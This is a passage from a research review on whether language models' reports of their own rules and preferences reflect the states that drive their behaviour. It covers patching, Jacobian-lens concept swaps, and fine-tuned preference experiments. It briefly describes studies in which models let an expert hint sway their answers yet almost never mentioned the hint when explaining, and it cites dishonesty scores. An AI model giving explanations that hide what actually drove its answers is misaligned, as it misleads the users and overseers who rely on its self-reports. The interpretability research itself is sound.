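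The label-swapping result also conflicts with the patching result. In the patching test, the model gave its label before it stated the rule. If a swapped label changes the rule about 90% of the time, patches that flipped the label should usually have changed the rule too, through the text, but they never did. The causal graph that the students favor also predicts co-flips, because it includes an influence from the label to the stated rule. The experiments may have used different standards for what counts as a changed rule, or the patched runs may not have fed the flipped label back into the text. Until someone resolves this conflict, the absence of co-flips is weak evidence for any of the routes.

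### When the prompt is enough

Even if a larger model labelled every object and stated every rule correctly, that would not settle the question, because the model could have worked out the rule from the examples, as with ArticulateRules. The test would also have to show what Singh and colleagues call *privileged access*, meaning that the report depends on internal states in a way that the input alone could not reproduce.

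One study that they re-examined gave models a fact they knew, such as that Paris is the capital of France, along with conflicting evidence for another city, such as Rome. The study used the models' activations to measure how strongly they represented each "belief", sorted the results into three categories, and asked the models to predict the category from 30 examples. Llama 3 70B predicted the category for the known fact correctly 46% of the time, and Gemma 3 27B did so 48% of the time.

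Singh and colleagues' classifiers scored 50% and 57%. They received only the initial vectors for two names, such as "France" and "Rome", and never saw the conflicting evidence. They had more training examples than the models, so the comparison is not quite even. Singh and colleagues suggest that the classifiers may have relied on something as simple as how common the names are.

The same study also injected a vector for the conflicting answer and found that the models' reports shifted. Its researchers took this as a sign of self-monitoring. Singh and colleagues reply that a model could compute its report from the names in the prompt. In that case, altering its representation of a name would shift the report whether or not the model monitors its beliefs.

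This objection also applies to co-flips. Suppose an experimenter patches the activation at the word "blue" in one of the labelled examples, and both the label and the stated rule change. The same thing would happen in a model that derived its stated rule afresh from the examples, because the altered example feeds into both computations. A co-flip is informative only if the patch acts after the model has combined the examples into a rule.

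### What a decisive test would need

Such a test could use two rules, "blue" and "circle":

1. Choose a model that labels objects well and states rules well when asked for each in a separate conversation.
2. Run it on examples of "circle" and save its activations from after the last example, before any test object appears.
3. Patch these into the same positions in a run with examples of "blue", and have the model label each of the 27 kinds of object in turn, without showing it its earlier labels.
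4. Apply the same patch in a new conversation that contains the "blue" examples and asks for the rule, with none of the model's own labels in the text.

The two rules give different labels for 12 of the 27 kinds of object, the six blue non-circles and the six non-blue circles. If the patched model's labels follow "circle" on those 12, the patch has changed the rule and not just how the model treats one object. The model should then state "circle" if it reads the rule directly and "blue" if it derives the rule afresh.

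The third step may be the hardest, because patching a single task vector left accuracy near chance on an earlier categorisation task. The experimenter might have to patch several positions together. If the labels don't follow the new rule after patching, the test can't show whether the stated rule changes with the classification.

If the description changed to "circle", the experiment would still need controls. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, developed such controls for a related question. The models answered multiple-choice questions accompanied by a sentence in which an expert endorsed a wrong option. In three models, this sentence raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked to explain their answers, three of the four models studied mentioned the expert in at most 1.8% of cases. The models might still have used the expert's opinion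 to produce the explanation without mentioning it, so Eftekharizadeh tested this by intervening on their activations.

The method compares each intervention with a control that resembles it in every respect that matters except the information under test:

specific effect = effect of the intervention − effect of the matched control

In the most striking case, Eftekharizadeh found a direction in the activations that predicted very accurately which option the expert had endorsed. Intervening along this direction changed the explanation clearly more than intervening along a random direction of similar geometry. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled endorsement labels reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect, so most of the effect did not depend on which option the expert had endorsed.

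For "wudsy", the equivalent control would be a patch built in the same way from examples with scrambled labels. The experimenter would also have to check that both patches change the activations by similar amounts. In a fourth model, one of Eftekharizadeh's tests passed its control, but the changes in activations were unequal, which made the result hard to interpret.

Counting flips also wastes information, because a patch can make a label or a rule more likely without changing the model's output. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, used a graded measure instead. They trained Qwen3-8B to say whether its answer to a question would change if someone removed a hint. During this training, they also kept its ordinary answers close to those of the original model. They then patched activations from one question into another and measured the effect on the score of the relevant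 output:

effect = (patched score − target score) / (source score − target score)

The source is the question that supplies the activations, and the target is the one that receives them. A value of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully reproduced the source's result. Guo and colleagues calculated this effect for the answer and for the explanation at each combination of layer and token. The two effects correlated at 0.89, compared with 0.53 in a model trained on explanations alone, with nothing to keep its answers from changing.

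Some correlation is unavoidable, because the explanation prompt contains the same question as the answer prompt. Patches at the question's words would also affect the explanation if the model produced it by answering the question again. The weaker correlation in the comparison model suggests that the shared question does not account for all of the 0.89. Training can apparently tie a model's explanations more closely to the computation behind its answers, at least for the effect of a hint. However, the trained model had learned to give such explanations from thousands of examples, while a model that has just inferred what "wudsy" means has usually had no training in reporting how it labels objects.

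## Swapping a verbalizable concept: reports change, automatic behaviour does not

The Brown students could change a model's label without changing the rule it stated. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported the reverse in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their intervention changed what the model said about a text but not how it handled the text. For example, the model said French when asked to name the language of a Spanish passage, but still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue it.

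The experiments in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) used no demonstrations. But they give the clearest evidence so far that a model can use one internal state to report a fact and a different one to act on it.

### The J-lens

The logit lens can miss states that later layers have yet to convert into words. It can also miss a state that would lead the model to say "Spanish" a sentence later but not immediately. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for what the remaining layers typically do.

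Suppose an experimenter makes a tiny change to the activation at layer ℓ and position t. The final activations at that position and at every later position t′ shift slightly in response. A Jacobian is a matrix that gives the shift for any small change. It varies with the prompt, so Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over a thousand short excerpts of ordinary text:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, over excerpts and over all positions t and t′ ≥ t

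They then decode an activation with

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here norm and W_U are the same final steps as in the logit lens, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves the activation unchanged, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

For example, suppose an activation is (0, 2) and only the first number counts towards "slow". The logit lens gives "slow" a score of 0. If later layers typically exchange the two numbers, J_ℓ turns the activation into (2, 0), and the score becomes 2.

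The two lenses agree closely in the last layers, but the J-lens gives readable words earlier. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 in Chinese for the antonym of "small", both lenses showed the English word "opposite", then "big" or "large", before the model answered in Chinese. The word "opposite" names the relation, although the prompt had explicitly asked for an antonym.

In the first third of the model, J-lens readings are mostly noise. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) attributes this partly to approximation error. The J-lens is a linear approximation to the relation between an activation and the average of the final activations that follow, but that relation is generally nonlinear.

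### The J-space and the swap

The J-lens assigns each token a direction in the model's activations. There are more tokens than dimensions, so a combination of enough directions could produce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of activations that can be produced by combining a few of these directions, usually at most 25, with no negative weights. An activation's J-space component is the nearest point to it in this set. This component typically accounts for less than a tenth of the variance in activations.

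To exchange one word for another, the researchers put the directions for the two words side by side in a matrix V and estimate how much of each the activation h contains. These two amounts are c = V†h, where V† is the pseudoinverse of V. They then set

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

where σ exchanges the two amounts. If h contains 5 units of "Soccer" and 1 of "Rugby", h′ contains 1 of "Soccer" and 5 of "Rugby". Everything at right angles to the two directions stays the same.

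In one test, the model silently chose a sport and then named it. It chose soccer, but after the swap it said "Rugby". That is weak evidence by itself, because the swap may just have made the word "Rugby" more likely, the kind of bypass Morris and Plunkett warn about.

A better test uses a concept that the model needs for its answer but doesn't output. The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" normally leads to "8". In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), replacing the concept "spider" with "ant" changed the answer to "6". Across 50 questions with a similar hidden step, such swaps produced the answer that matched the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5. Replacing "France" with "China" likewise changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency.

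The swap worked less well for other kinds of concept. Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, it succeeded in 76 of 192 trials. Countries accounted for 42 of the successes and numbers for none. Doubling the strength of the swap raised the total to 101. A failed swap may therefore mean only that the J-lens direction for a word doesn't match the model's representation of the concept.

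### Naming Spanish and writing Spanish

In the language experiment, the model read a short passage and did several tasks that depended on its language, which the passage never named. The researchers swapped the language's name for another across the tokens of the question. These are the results for a Spanish passage:

| Task | Normal answer | After swapping "Spanish" for "French" |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
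| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language, with a French sentence inserted | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the swap changed the language the model named and the answers it inferred from that language in nearly every trial. It had little effect on how the model continued the passage or whether it detected a switch. The J-lens showed the language's name about equally often in all these tasks, so the name was decodable even where the model didn't use it.

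Whether the model's report is grounded therefore depends on which behaviour it is supposed to explain. The state that makes the model say "Spanish" also helps cause the answer "García Márquez", so the report is grounded for that answer. The model's fluent Spanish continuation has some other immediate cause, though both the continuation and the report depend more distantly on the words of the passage.

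The swap's location leaves some doubt about this. The researchers changed activations only at the question's tokens, so the model could still use the unaltered activations at the passage. It may have continued in Spanish by using a copy of the same state elsewhere. But if so, that copy didn't correct the model's report.

### The length of a line

The line-width experiment avoids this problem because the researchers made the swap at every position. The model read passages with line breaks at a regular width, and to continue them in the same layout, it had to track how many characters a line contains. The researchers compared three tasks: continuing the text, stating the number of characters in a line, and giving the first letter of that number.

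The model did all three correctly on nearly all eleven passages. For one passage, it gave the line length as 46. The researchers then swapped the directions for numbers in the forties with those for the corresponding numbers in the sixties.

| Task | Numbers in the J-lens | Normal result | After the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | None | Line break in about the right place | No change |
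| State the length | At 20 positions | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of the length | At more than 20 positions | F | S |

The last row matters because the model never had to output a number. It needed the number in a form it could use for an unfamiliar task, and the J-lens showed number words at more positions than when the model reported the length directly.

The unchanged line break is weak evidence if the directions for "46" and "66" are both nearly absent, because swapping them then does almost nothing. Better evidence is that the model broke its lines correctly without any number in the J-lens, so it must have represented the length in another form. The number word appeared only when the model was asked a question that required it.

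### Parts of speech and tense

The researchers found a similar result with grammar. They showed the model a text whose next word should be an adjective, preceded by one of two questions. When asked for the next word, the model correctly chose an adjective, "unacceptable", but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the J-lens. When asked for the next word's part of speech, the model answered "adjective", and adjective-related words appeared in the J-lens at three positions in the text.

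Tense worked the same way. The model continued a story in the past tense without the word "past" appearing, but the word did appear when the model was asked when the events took place. The same pattern held for British spelling, tone, formality, and singular and plural.

These questions came before the text, so they could affect how the model processed each word. A question asked after a list of demonstrations can't do this, because later tokens in a transformer don't affect how earlier ones are processed. A word such as "opposite" would have to be represented already, or become represented once the model reads the question. Models might therefore state rules better if the request came before the demonstrations, which would be easy to test.

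Another experiment separated the name of a property from the property itself. The researchers built probes for properties such as tense and removed the probes' J-space component. A past-tense sentence moved the tense probe by about six standard deviations, but "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking. Telling the model to imagine that a text had some other property usually raised that property's name in the J-lens by several standard deviations but hardly moved the probe.

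A task name in the J-lens could be misleading in the same way. If "opposite" appeared after antonym demonstrations, the model might be representing that concept without using it to produce its answers. The model might also give opposites without the word appearing in the J-lens.

### The small part of a concept that reaches speech

The swaps show that J-lens directions can change a report, but other directions for the same concept might do so just as well. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues built a concept vector by taking the model's activation before it replied to "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. They split this vector into a J-space part, made from 16 word directions, and a remainder. The J-space part typically accounted for 6 to 7% of the vector's variance.

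They repeated the test in which the model thinks of an item and names it, scaling each part to the same strength. They also ran a similar comparison on questions with a hidden step, such as the one about the spider. In that comparison, the J-space part contained roughly 10 to 15% of the variance.

| What the researchers swapped | New item among the model's top five outputs | Answer changed on questions with a hidden step |
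|---|---|---|
| J-lens word directions | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the relevant word directions held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The last row suggests that the remainder acts mainly by causing later layers to bring the word back into the J-space. Preventing this removed most or all of the remainder's effect.

The naming result partly follows from the method, since the J-lens selects directions by their average effect on the words a model produces. The hidden-step result is more surprising, because the swapped word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) proves that a direction selected this way can account for arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much of the variance, so the small share isn't remarkable by itself.

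The split is consistent with Todd and colleagues' work on task vectors, in which they could not rebuild a working antonym vector from the 100 most likely words it decodes to. In both cases, the part of a vector that decodes to words can be quite separate from the part that has other effects. But Todd and colleagues used the logit lens on GPT-J and never asked the model to describe the task, so the two results are only loosely comparable.

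### Removing the strongest words

Gurnee and colleagues also removed J-space content more broadly. They set the ten most active word directions to zero at each position over a range of layers. They left the directions for words the model was likely to say next unchanged, so that they wouldn't simply block the answer.

They then tested the ablation on 14 tasks. Even its heaviest version had little effect on classifying sentiment, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, picking the odd one out, answering multiple-choice questions or finding an answer in a passage. But it made Sonnet 4.5 perform well below Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, at completing analogies, translating, summarising, writing sonnets, decoding a simple cipher, answering trivia questions and reasoning in several steps.

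Written reasoning made the model less dependent on the J-space. After the ablation, the model solved school mathematics problems much better when it could write out the steps than when it had to answer directly. Once it had written a step, it no longer had to hold that step internally.

The researchers interpret the spared tasks as automatic and the impaired ones as requiring flexible thought, but the split may also reflect the kind of output. In most of the spared tasks, the model chooses from a few options or copies words from a text, whereas in most of the impaired ones it produces its own answer. Trivia questions are also hard to fit into the first interpretation, because they seem to need little more than recall.

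Under either reading, the results suggest that demonstrated tasks may not all behave alike. Sorting strings by whether they contain "card" resembles the classification tasks that survived, while producing "slow" from "fast" after two pairs of opposites is more like completing an analogy. If antonyms depend on the J-space, a word such as "opposite" could help produce both the answer and the stated rule. But if string classification doesn't depend on it, a model could classify well without having such a word to report. This is speculative, since the researchers tested neither task.

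### Reports of an injected concept

Direct reading requires attention heads to carry the task state forward to the description. Concept injection experiments, which Lindsey introduced in 2025, show that attention heads can do this for single words. In these experiments, researchers tell the model that someone may have implanted a thought in its activations and ask it to identify the thought.

Gurnee and colleagues injected the direction for "lightning" while the model was reading the user's message. The model later said it had detected lightning, but it didn't say the word earlier in its reply, so the injection didn't just make "lightning" more likely everywhere. The same method worked for most of the concepts they tried.

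The researchers also identified attention heads that are especially good at copying J-lens directions between positions. Switching off the top 1% of these heads cut the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%, while switching off random heads in the same layers did not lower the rate. Switching off the copying heads changed the model's most likely next word at only 5% of positions in ordinary text, compared with 2% for the random heads.

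The same heads would be good candidates for carrying a task's name from the demonstrations to the description. An experimenter could switch them off and check whether the model still gives antonyms but can no longer state the rule. That result would be evidence that the stated rule depends on information carried by these heads, but it would not show that this information comes from the state that produces the answers.

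In Zou and colleagues' September 2026 mechanistic study of introspection, models located an inserted concept. This also supports the general point that earlier internal states can affect what a model reports. But an inserted concept is an unusual signal, and detecting it may use different mechanisms from describing an ordinary task.

### The parallel with the articulation gap

GPT-3 could sort strings by a rule that it could hardly ever state. The line-width experiment shows one way this might happen. A model can use information in a form suited to one task but need a further step to put that information into words. If that step fails, the model can still do the task but can't describe the rule it is using.

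In Gurnee and colleagues' experiments, though, the step almost always worked. When asked, the model correctly named the language, the line length and the part of speech, so the experiments don't reproduce an articulation gap. They do show that a correct report can depend on a state that the behaviour doesn't need, which would make such a gap possible.

The states that support a model's reports can also shape its behaviour, so the two are not generally independent. In another experiment, the researchers trained Haiku 4.5 only on how it should respond if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect on its principles. The model then became more honest even when nobody asked it to reflect. Its dishonesty score on one test fell from 0.25 to 0.07, then rose to 0.22 when the researchers removed 176 word directions related to ethics and reflection.

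The experiments are limited as evidence about stated rules, mainly because a passage's language, line length and grammar are properties of a text. The model learned to recognise Spanish in training, and anyone who reads the passage can check the answer. A rule such as "give the opposite" is a relation that the model must infer from several demonstrations and then apply to a new word. None of the experiments gave the model worked examples of a task and asked it for the rule, and the paper mentions function and task vectors only in a sentence on related work.

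In the closest experiment, the model read lists of words. After eight animals, the J-lens showed mostly animal names, including many that hadn't appeared yet. When the list switched to colors, color words replaced them almost at once. The model had evidently picked up what the examples had in common, but represented the category largely through its members. This resembles the task vectors in GPT-J that decoded to city names instead of "capital". A model that relied on such a state to describe the list would still have to find the word "animal".

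Another test comes closer to learning a rule from the prompt. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache describe it in their commentary on the paper, one of three that Anthropic invited (*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, 2026). The model reads sequences in which the first word determines the last. For example, whenever "violin" comes first, "river" comes last, with other words in between. In preliminary results, removing J-space content made the model worse at predicting the last word when the gap was long, but not when the two words were adjacent.

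With no gap, the model can copy whatever followed "violin" before, as induction heads do. The longer version seems to need more than copying, and the extra part depends on the J-space. The result suggests the J-space could matter for some patterns learned in context, though the test measured only predictions and didn't ask the model to state the pattern.

For antonyms, the corresponding test would be to give the model antonym demonstrations, replace its internal state for "opposite" with the one for "plural", and ask for an answer and a description of the rule in separate conversations. If the model still answered "slow" for "fast" but described the rule as "make it plural", the description would depend on a state that the answer didn't need. If both changed, and the swap didn't also make the model talk about plurals in reply to an unrelated question, that state would be a cause of both.

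### What the J-lens can miss

The standard J-lens covers only single-token concepts, so "blackmail" shows up as the fragment "black". Gurnee and colleagues built an extension for longer words and phrases. It decodes "blackmail" correctly, but in early layers it tends to skip ahead to the model's final answer.

A list of active words also doesn't show how they fit together. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to many different thoughts. This is a serious limitation for rules, because "contains the word 'suffix'" and "does not contain the word 'suffix'" share nearly all their words. Fine-tuned GPT-3 stated a rule with the right word but left out the "not", and the J-lens might not reveal whether that error was already present inside the model.

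Averaging also makes the method favor directions that have much the same effect in every context, according to *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*. A rule such as "today is opposite day" instead changes how the model must process everything else. The antonym vector similarly leads to "slow" after "fast" and "cold" after "hot", so its effect on any one word could largely average out. The J-lens may therefore be better at finding the name of a task than the state that carries it out.

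In another of the commentaries, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, raises the related possibility that the J-lens could miss a concept that only one circuit writes and only one other circuit reads. A concept that many parts of a model use should have one consistent direction, because that is an efficient way to share it, but a concept passed between two circuits doesn't need one. A task state might be either kind of concept.

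In the remaining commentary, the philosopher Patrick Butlin and three colleagues accept that some of the model's states are privileged for report and reasoning, but they are less sure that these states form a single system. Different kinds of content might reach the model's reports through mechanisms that have little in common. If so, a result about the names of languages need not hold for the names of tasks.

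Nanda and two collaborators also tried to replicate the work on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, using only 25 text excerpts to build the lens. Nanda considers the core claims replicated, but the results were mixed:

| Experiment | Result in Qwen |
|---|---|
| Swapping the item that the model names | Weak but positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind on request | Moderate success |
| Hidden steps in another language | Replicated |
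| Hidden steps in factual questions | Swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the hidden step |
| Planned rhymes and mental arithmetic | Did not replicate |

The result for factual questions weakens the case that Qwen works through the hidden step, because a swap of "France" could succeed just by resembling a swap of "Paris". Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy, and thinks that mistakes in the replication or Qwen's weaker abilities could explain the outright failures. The replication did not include the language or line-width swaps, so the evidence that swaps change reports but not automatic behaviour still comes only from sets of eight and eleven passages in Anthropic's own models.

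## Learned preferences that a model acts on before it can report them

When a model learns a rule from demonstrations, the demonstrations are usually still in the prompt when someone asks for the rule, so the model can work it out again. Researchers can avoid this by fine-tuning a preference into a model's weights and asking about it in a new conversation. The prompt then contains neither examples of the preference nor the model's own earlier answers, so an accurate report has to draw on something that training stored in the model.

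A rule picked up from a prompt exists only in the activations for that prompt, whereas a fine-tuned preference is stored in weights that act at every position in every conversation. Findings about one may therefore not carry over to the other.

### Random preferences for fictitious characters

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices on behalf of 100 fictitious characters, such as Macbeth choosing between condos. Each option had five attributes, and each character had a random weight from −100 to 100 for each attribute. The training data contained 5,000 choices but did not include the weights.

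Atkinson and colleagues, who later reused this design, write a character's score for an option x as

U(x) = Σ p_i · (x_i − min_i) / (max_i − min_i)

where p_i is the weight on attribute i, and the fraction shows how far up its range the attribute is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a character gives hotel noise a weight of 100 and room size a weight of −40. Hotel A is halfway up the range for noise and three-quarters of the way up for room size, so it scores 50 − 30 = 20. Hotel B is a quarter of the way up both ranges and scores 25 − 10 = 15. The character chooses hotel A. Few people want a noisy hotel with small rooms, so a model couldn't guess these weights from common sense.

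Plunkett and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the models' choices to estimate the weights the models had learned. The learned weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 and 0.87 in the two models. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked each model how heavily it had weighted each attribute, and the reports correlated with the learned weights at 0.54 and 0.50. Reports from the models without this fine-tuning barely correlated with the learned weights (0.10 and −0.01), so general knowledge about the characters doesn't explain the result.

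The researchers then trained the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlation rose to about 0.75, close to the highest found in studies of people on similar tasks, about 0.80. For 100 new characters, for whom the models had learned no special preferences, training on reports raised the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini. This result is harder to interpret because the weights were no longer random. A model that uses common sense to choose a cereal for Jean Valjean could use the same common sense to describe the choice.

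Singh and colleagues credit the study with strong controls against inference from the prompt, but the reports may still not be grounded. Plunkett and colleagues, in their own summary of the work, describe an alternative they call "cached self-knowledge". Fine-tuning might create a process for making choices and, separately, a stored fact such as "I care a lot about noise". The report would then be accurate because both came from the same training, without depending on the process it describes. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* treats this as a general problem for experiments that instill a trait by fine-tuning and then ask the model about it. Better prompt controls can't solve it, because both accounts predict the same reports. GPT-4o is a closed model, so the researchers could not look inside it to see which account was right.

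### Good choices first, good reports later

Atkinson and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen3, a family of open models. They trained only low-rank adapters (LoRA), which leave a model's original weight matrices unchanged and add a small trainable correction to each. The training data again contained only choices.

For each character, they compared three sets of weights: the intended ones, those inferred from 16 of the model's choices, and the average of 24 reports. The correlation between the first two shows how well the model learned to choose. The correlation between its choices and its reports, which they call faithfulness, shows how accurate the reports are. These are the results for one 32-billion-parameter model at two points in training:

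| Training step | Choices against intended weights | Reports against choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

By step 1,000, the model had trained on about 32,000 choices, at 32 per step. It chose well but could hardly describe how it was choosing. By step 3,000 it could describe this, although nobody had trained it to do so. Sherburn and colleagues' fine-tuned GPT-3 never stated its rule correctly. It might have been at a similar early stage, but this is only a guess because they used a different model and kind of rule.

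The delay does not always occur. The researchers picked this training configuration from 15 candidates, partly because its reports were accurate at step 2,000. When they repeated the search with Gemma 4, only some runs of the 31-billion-parameter model produced accurate reports, and in those runs the reports improved together with the choices. In the other runs, the model learned to choose well but its reports stayed poor.

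In an earlier comparison of five sizes of Qwen3, all the models learned to choose about equally well. Before training, all but the smallest gave reports that matched their choices better than chance, presumably because both drew on common sense. Training on random preferences eliminated this agreement, and only the 32-billion-parameter model began to recover it.

### Where the preferences are stored

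Atkinson and colleagues then looked for a structural difference between the two checkpoints. They removed the adapter from more and more of the model's 64 layers, starting once from the bottom and once from the top, and noted the layer where the choices and reports had changed by half. This point came five to six layers earlier at step 3,000 than at step 1,000. The information about the characters' preferences had apparently moved towards the start of the network.

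This could have been a side effect of longer training, so the researchers also controlled the location directly. Qwen3-14B has 40 layers, and its reports were poor when the adapter covered all of them. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, the reports became much more accurate, and the model still chose fairly well (0.75 or better). They then froze the early layers and trained only the later ones. Report accuracy was about zero with the first 20 or more layers frozen and negative with 5 to 15 frozen, so having fewer trainable weights did not explain the improvement.

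When only the first five layers were frozen in the reversed experiment, the model could still have stored the preferences in layers 10 to 20, but its reports were no better. Training on choices evidently doesn't favor the layers that make good reports possible. It may use later layers whenever they are available, since those are enough to get the choices right.

The researchers suggest that Qwen already has mechanisms for putting preferences into words, and that these can only use information from earlier layers. If a mechanism at layer 38 turns preferences into reported numbers, and the adapter adds the preference at layer 49, the mechanism can't use it. The added preference can still change the choice between "A" and "B", because that takes only a small adjustment just before the output.

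This explains the freezing results well, but it is still a hypothesis. The researchers did not identify the mechanisms that produce the reports, and they don't know why the preferences move to earlier layers during training. If the same idea applies to rules learned from demonstrations, models should state a task better when its internal state forms in earlier layers. This would be worth testing across tasks, though a state formed from a prompt, unlike a preference in the weights, must also move from one position to another.

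### Attribution patching in plain words

Where the preferences are located may explain why some reports are accurate. To find out whether the reports are grounded, Atkinson and colleagues asked whether the same parts of the adapter produce both the choices and the reports.

Activation patching could answer this, but it needs a separate run for every component, and an adapter has a great many. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, describes a shortcut that estimates all the effects at once. It uses gradients, which measure how much the output would respond to a tiny change in each activation:

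estimated effect = (new activation − old activation) × gradient

Suppose a patch would raise an activation from 2 to 5, and the output rises by 0.1 for each unit of activation. The estimated effect is 3 × 0.1 = 0.3, which the experimenter can calculate without running the patch. Nanda estimates that this method is about 30,000 times faster than patching when applied to every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

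The estimate assumes that the output responds at a constant rate throughout the change. Nanda found this assumption reasonable for small activations, such as the output of one head, but poor for the whole residual stream, and recommends using the method to find candidates to test properly. Atkinson and colleagues reduced the error by gradually turning the adapter on and averaging the gradients at seven points along the way. They found no clear difference between accurate and inaccurate reporters when they used a single point, but a stable difference when they used four or more.

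This gives one list of scores for choosing and another for reporting, with an entry for each small part of the adapter. *Attribution similarity* is the cosine similarity between the two lists. For example, if an adapter had three parts, with scores of (4, 1, 0) for choosing and (3, 0, 1) for reporting, the similarity would be 0.92, because both tasks rely mainly on the first part. If the scores for reporting were (0, 1, 4) instead, it would be only 0.06.

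### Whether choices and reports share weights

To get many models to compare, the researchers froze the checkpoints from steps 1,000 and 3,000 and trained a very small adapter on each for one new character, using the same data for both. They kept 32 pairs in which both models chose well but only the one built on the later checkpoint reported accurately.

| Measure | Inaccurate reporters | Accurate reporters |
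|---|---|---|
| Average attribution similarity | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Layer that matters most for choosing | 49 | 38 |
| Layer that matters most for reporting | 38 | 38 |

The 95% confidence interval for the difference in similarity is 0.16 to 0.36. Selecting only clear-cut pairs could have exaggerated the difference, but it was still 0.21 in ten unfiltered pairs.

The layer results fit the hypothesis about location. Reporting depends most on layer 38 in both groups, including the one whose reports are wrong. The groups differ in the layer where the adapter most affects the choices, and the reports are accurate when that layer is also 38.

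These scores are estimates, so the researchers checked them with an intervention. They ranked an adapter's weight matrices by importance for one task, switched on only the top k, and tested the model on the other task. Their measure was

share recovered = 1 − D(full, top k) / D(full, none)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two models' output probabilities differ. If, for instance, the model without the adapter has a divergence of 2 from the full model, and the partly activated one has a divergence of 0.5, the selected matrices recover 75% of the adapter's effect. Accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices than inaccurate ones to recover the same share. Even randomly chosen matrices recovered more in the accurate group. The researchers take this as a further sign of sharing, though it could also mean that those adapters spread their effects more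 evenly.

This is the best evidence so far against cached self-knowledge in this setting. If training had stored a description of the preferences separately from the process that makes the choices, the two tasks should have relied on different parts of the adapter, and accurate reports would have gone with low similarity. In the accurate group, the weights that matter for choosing also matter for reporting, as expected if choosing and reporting share a proximal cause.

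This does not show that the model's choices and reports share a *state*, because the same weights could add one thing to the activations when the model is choosing and another when it is reporting. A more direct test would be to take a model that reports its preferences accurately, reverse the part of its activations that represents, say, a liking for noise, and see whether it then both chooses quiet hotels and reports a negative weight for noise.

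### What the method leaves unexplained

Attribution similarity separates groups of models much better than individual ones. It varied widely among the accurate reporters (a standard deviation of 0.26), and some scored as low as inaccurate reporters. Atkinson and colleagues think some of these may be correct confabulators, whose reports are right for an unrelated reason. They might also be grounded reporters that the method fails to detect. In a comparison of 100 characters within the step-1,000 checkpoint, similarity weakly predicted which characters the reports were better for (a correlation of 0.20, with a confidence interval that nearly reaches zero).

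All of these results come from small adapters, and full fine-tuning could store preferences differently. The preferences are also unusually simple, since five numbers describe each one completely.

The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models chose well, but their reports correlated *negatively* with their choices. Because the weights were random, guessing should have produced a correlation near zero. Some information about the learned preferences probably reached the reports, but with the sign reversed, so a report could be grounded in those preferences and still be wrong. Atkinson and colleagues note that the 14-billion-parameter model shows the same pattern when its later layers are trainable, and speculate that smaller models form only the late kind of representation. That might explain why the smaller models' reports are inaccurate, but not why they are reversed.

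In the main experiments, Qwen answered immediately. When the researchers let the 32-billion-parameter model reason in writing first, its reports were fairly accurate throughout training, with no collapse at the early checkpoints. They tested only one training run this way, but the result suggests that the model already had usable information about its preferences at the early checkpoints and failed to report them only when it answered without reasoning.

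The location hypothesis can accommodate this. Anything the model writes is fed back in at the first layer, so reasoning can carry information from late layers to the mechanisms that produce reports. But the model could also have worked through a few hypothetical choices in its reasoning and inferred its preference weights from its answers. Accurate reports are therefore weaker evidence of direct reading when the model reasons first than when it answers at once.

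### One vector that changes both behaviour and description

If a single internal change can make a model both follow a rule and describe it, the behavior and the description must share a cause. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found such changes in Gemma 3 12B in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. Out-of-context reasoning means using information from fine-tuning in prompts quite unlike the training data. In one of their tasks, from *Connecting the Dots*, the model learns to predict the outputs of a function with a meaningless name, such as "abcdef". It then has to say what the function does, for example that it returns 3x + 2.

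Wang and colleagues compared what a trained adapter adds to the model's activations on 20 tokens from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. On nearly every token in both texts, the adapter's contribution lay along the same line, so the adapter was behaving much like a steering vector. When they extracted this vector and added it to the original model, it reproduced at least part of the adapter's effect.

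They also trained a vector directly, without the adapter. For the function task, they added it only at the tokens of the function's name and trained it only to produce correct outputs. The model could still identify the function. The training did not require the vector to encode a separate description, so the description probably came from how the model already processes such a vector. They propose that the model already represents many general concepts in a form that several of its circuits can use, so a vector that activates such a concept changes both the model's behaviour and its answers to questions about that behaviour.

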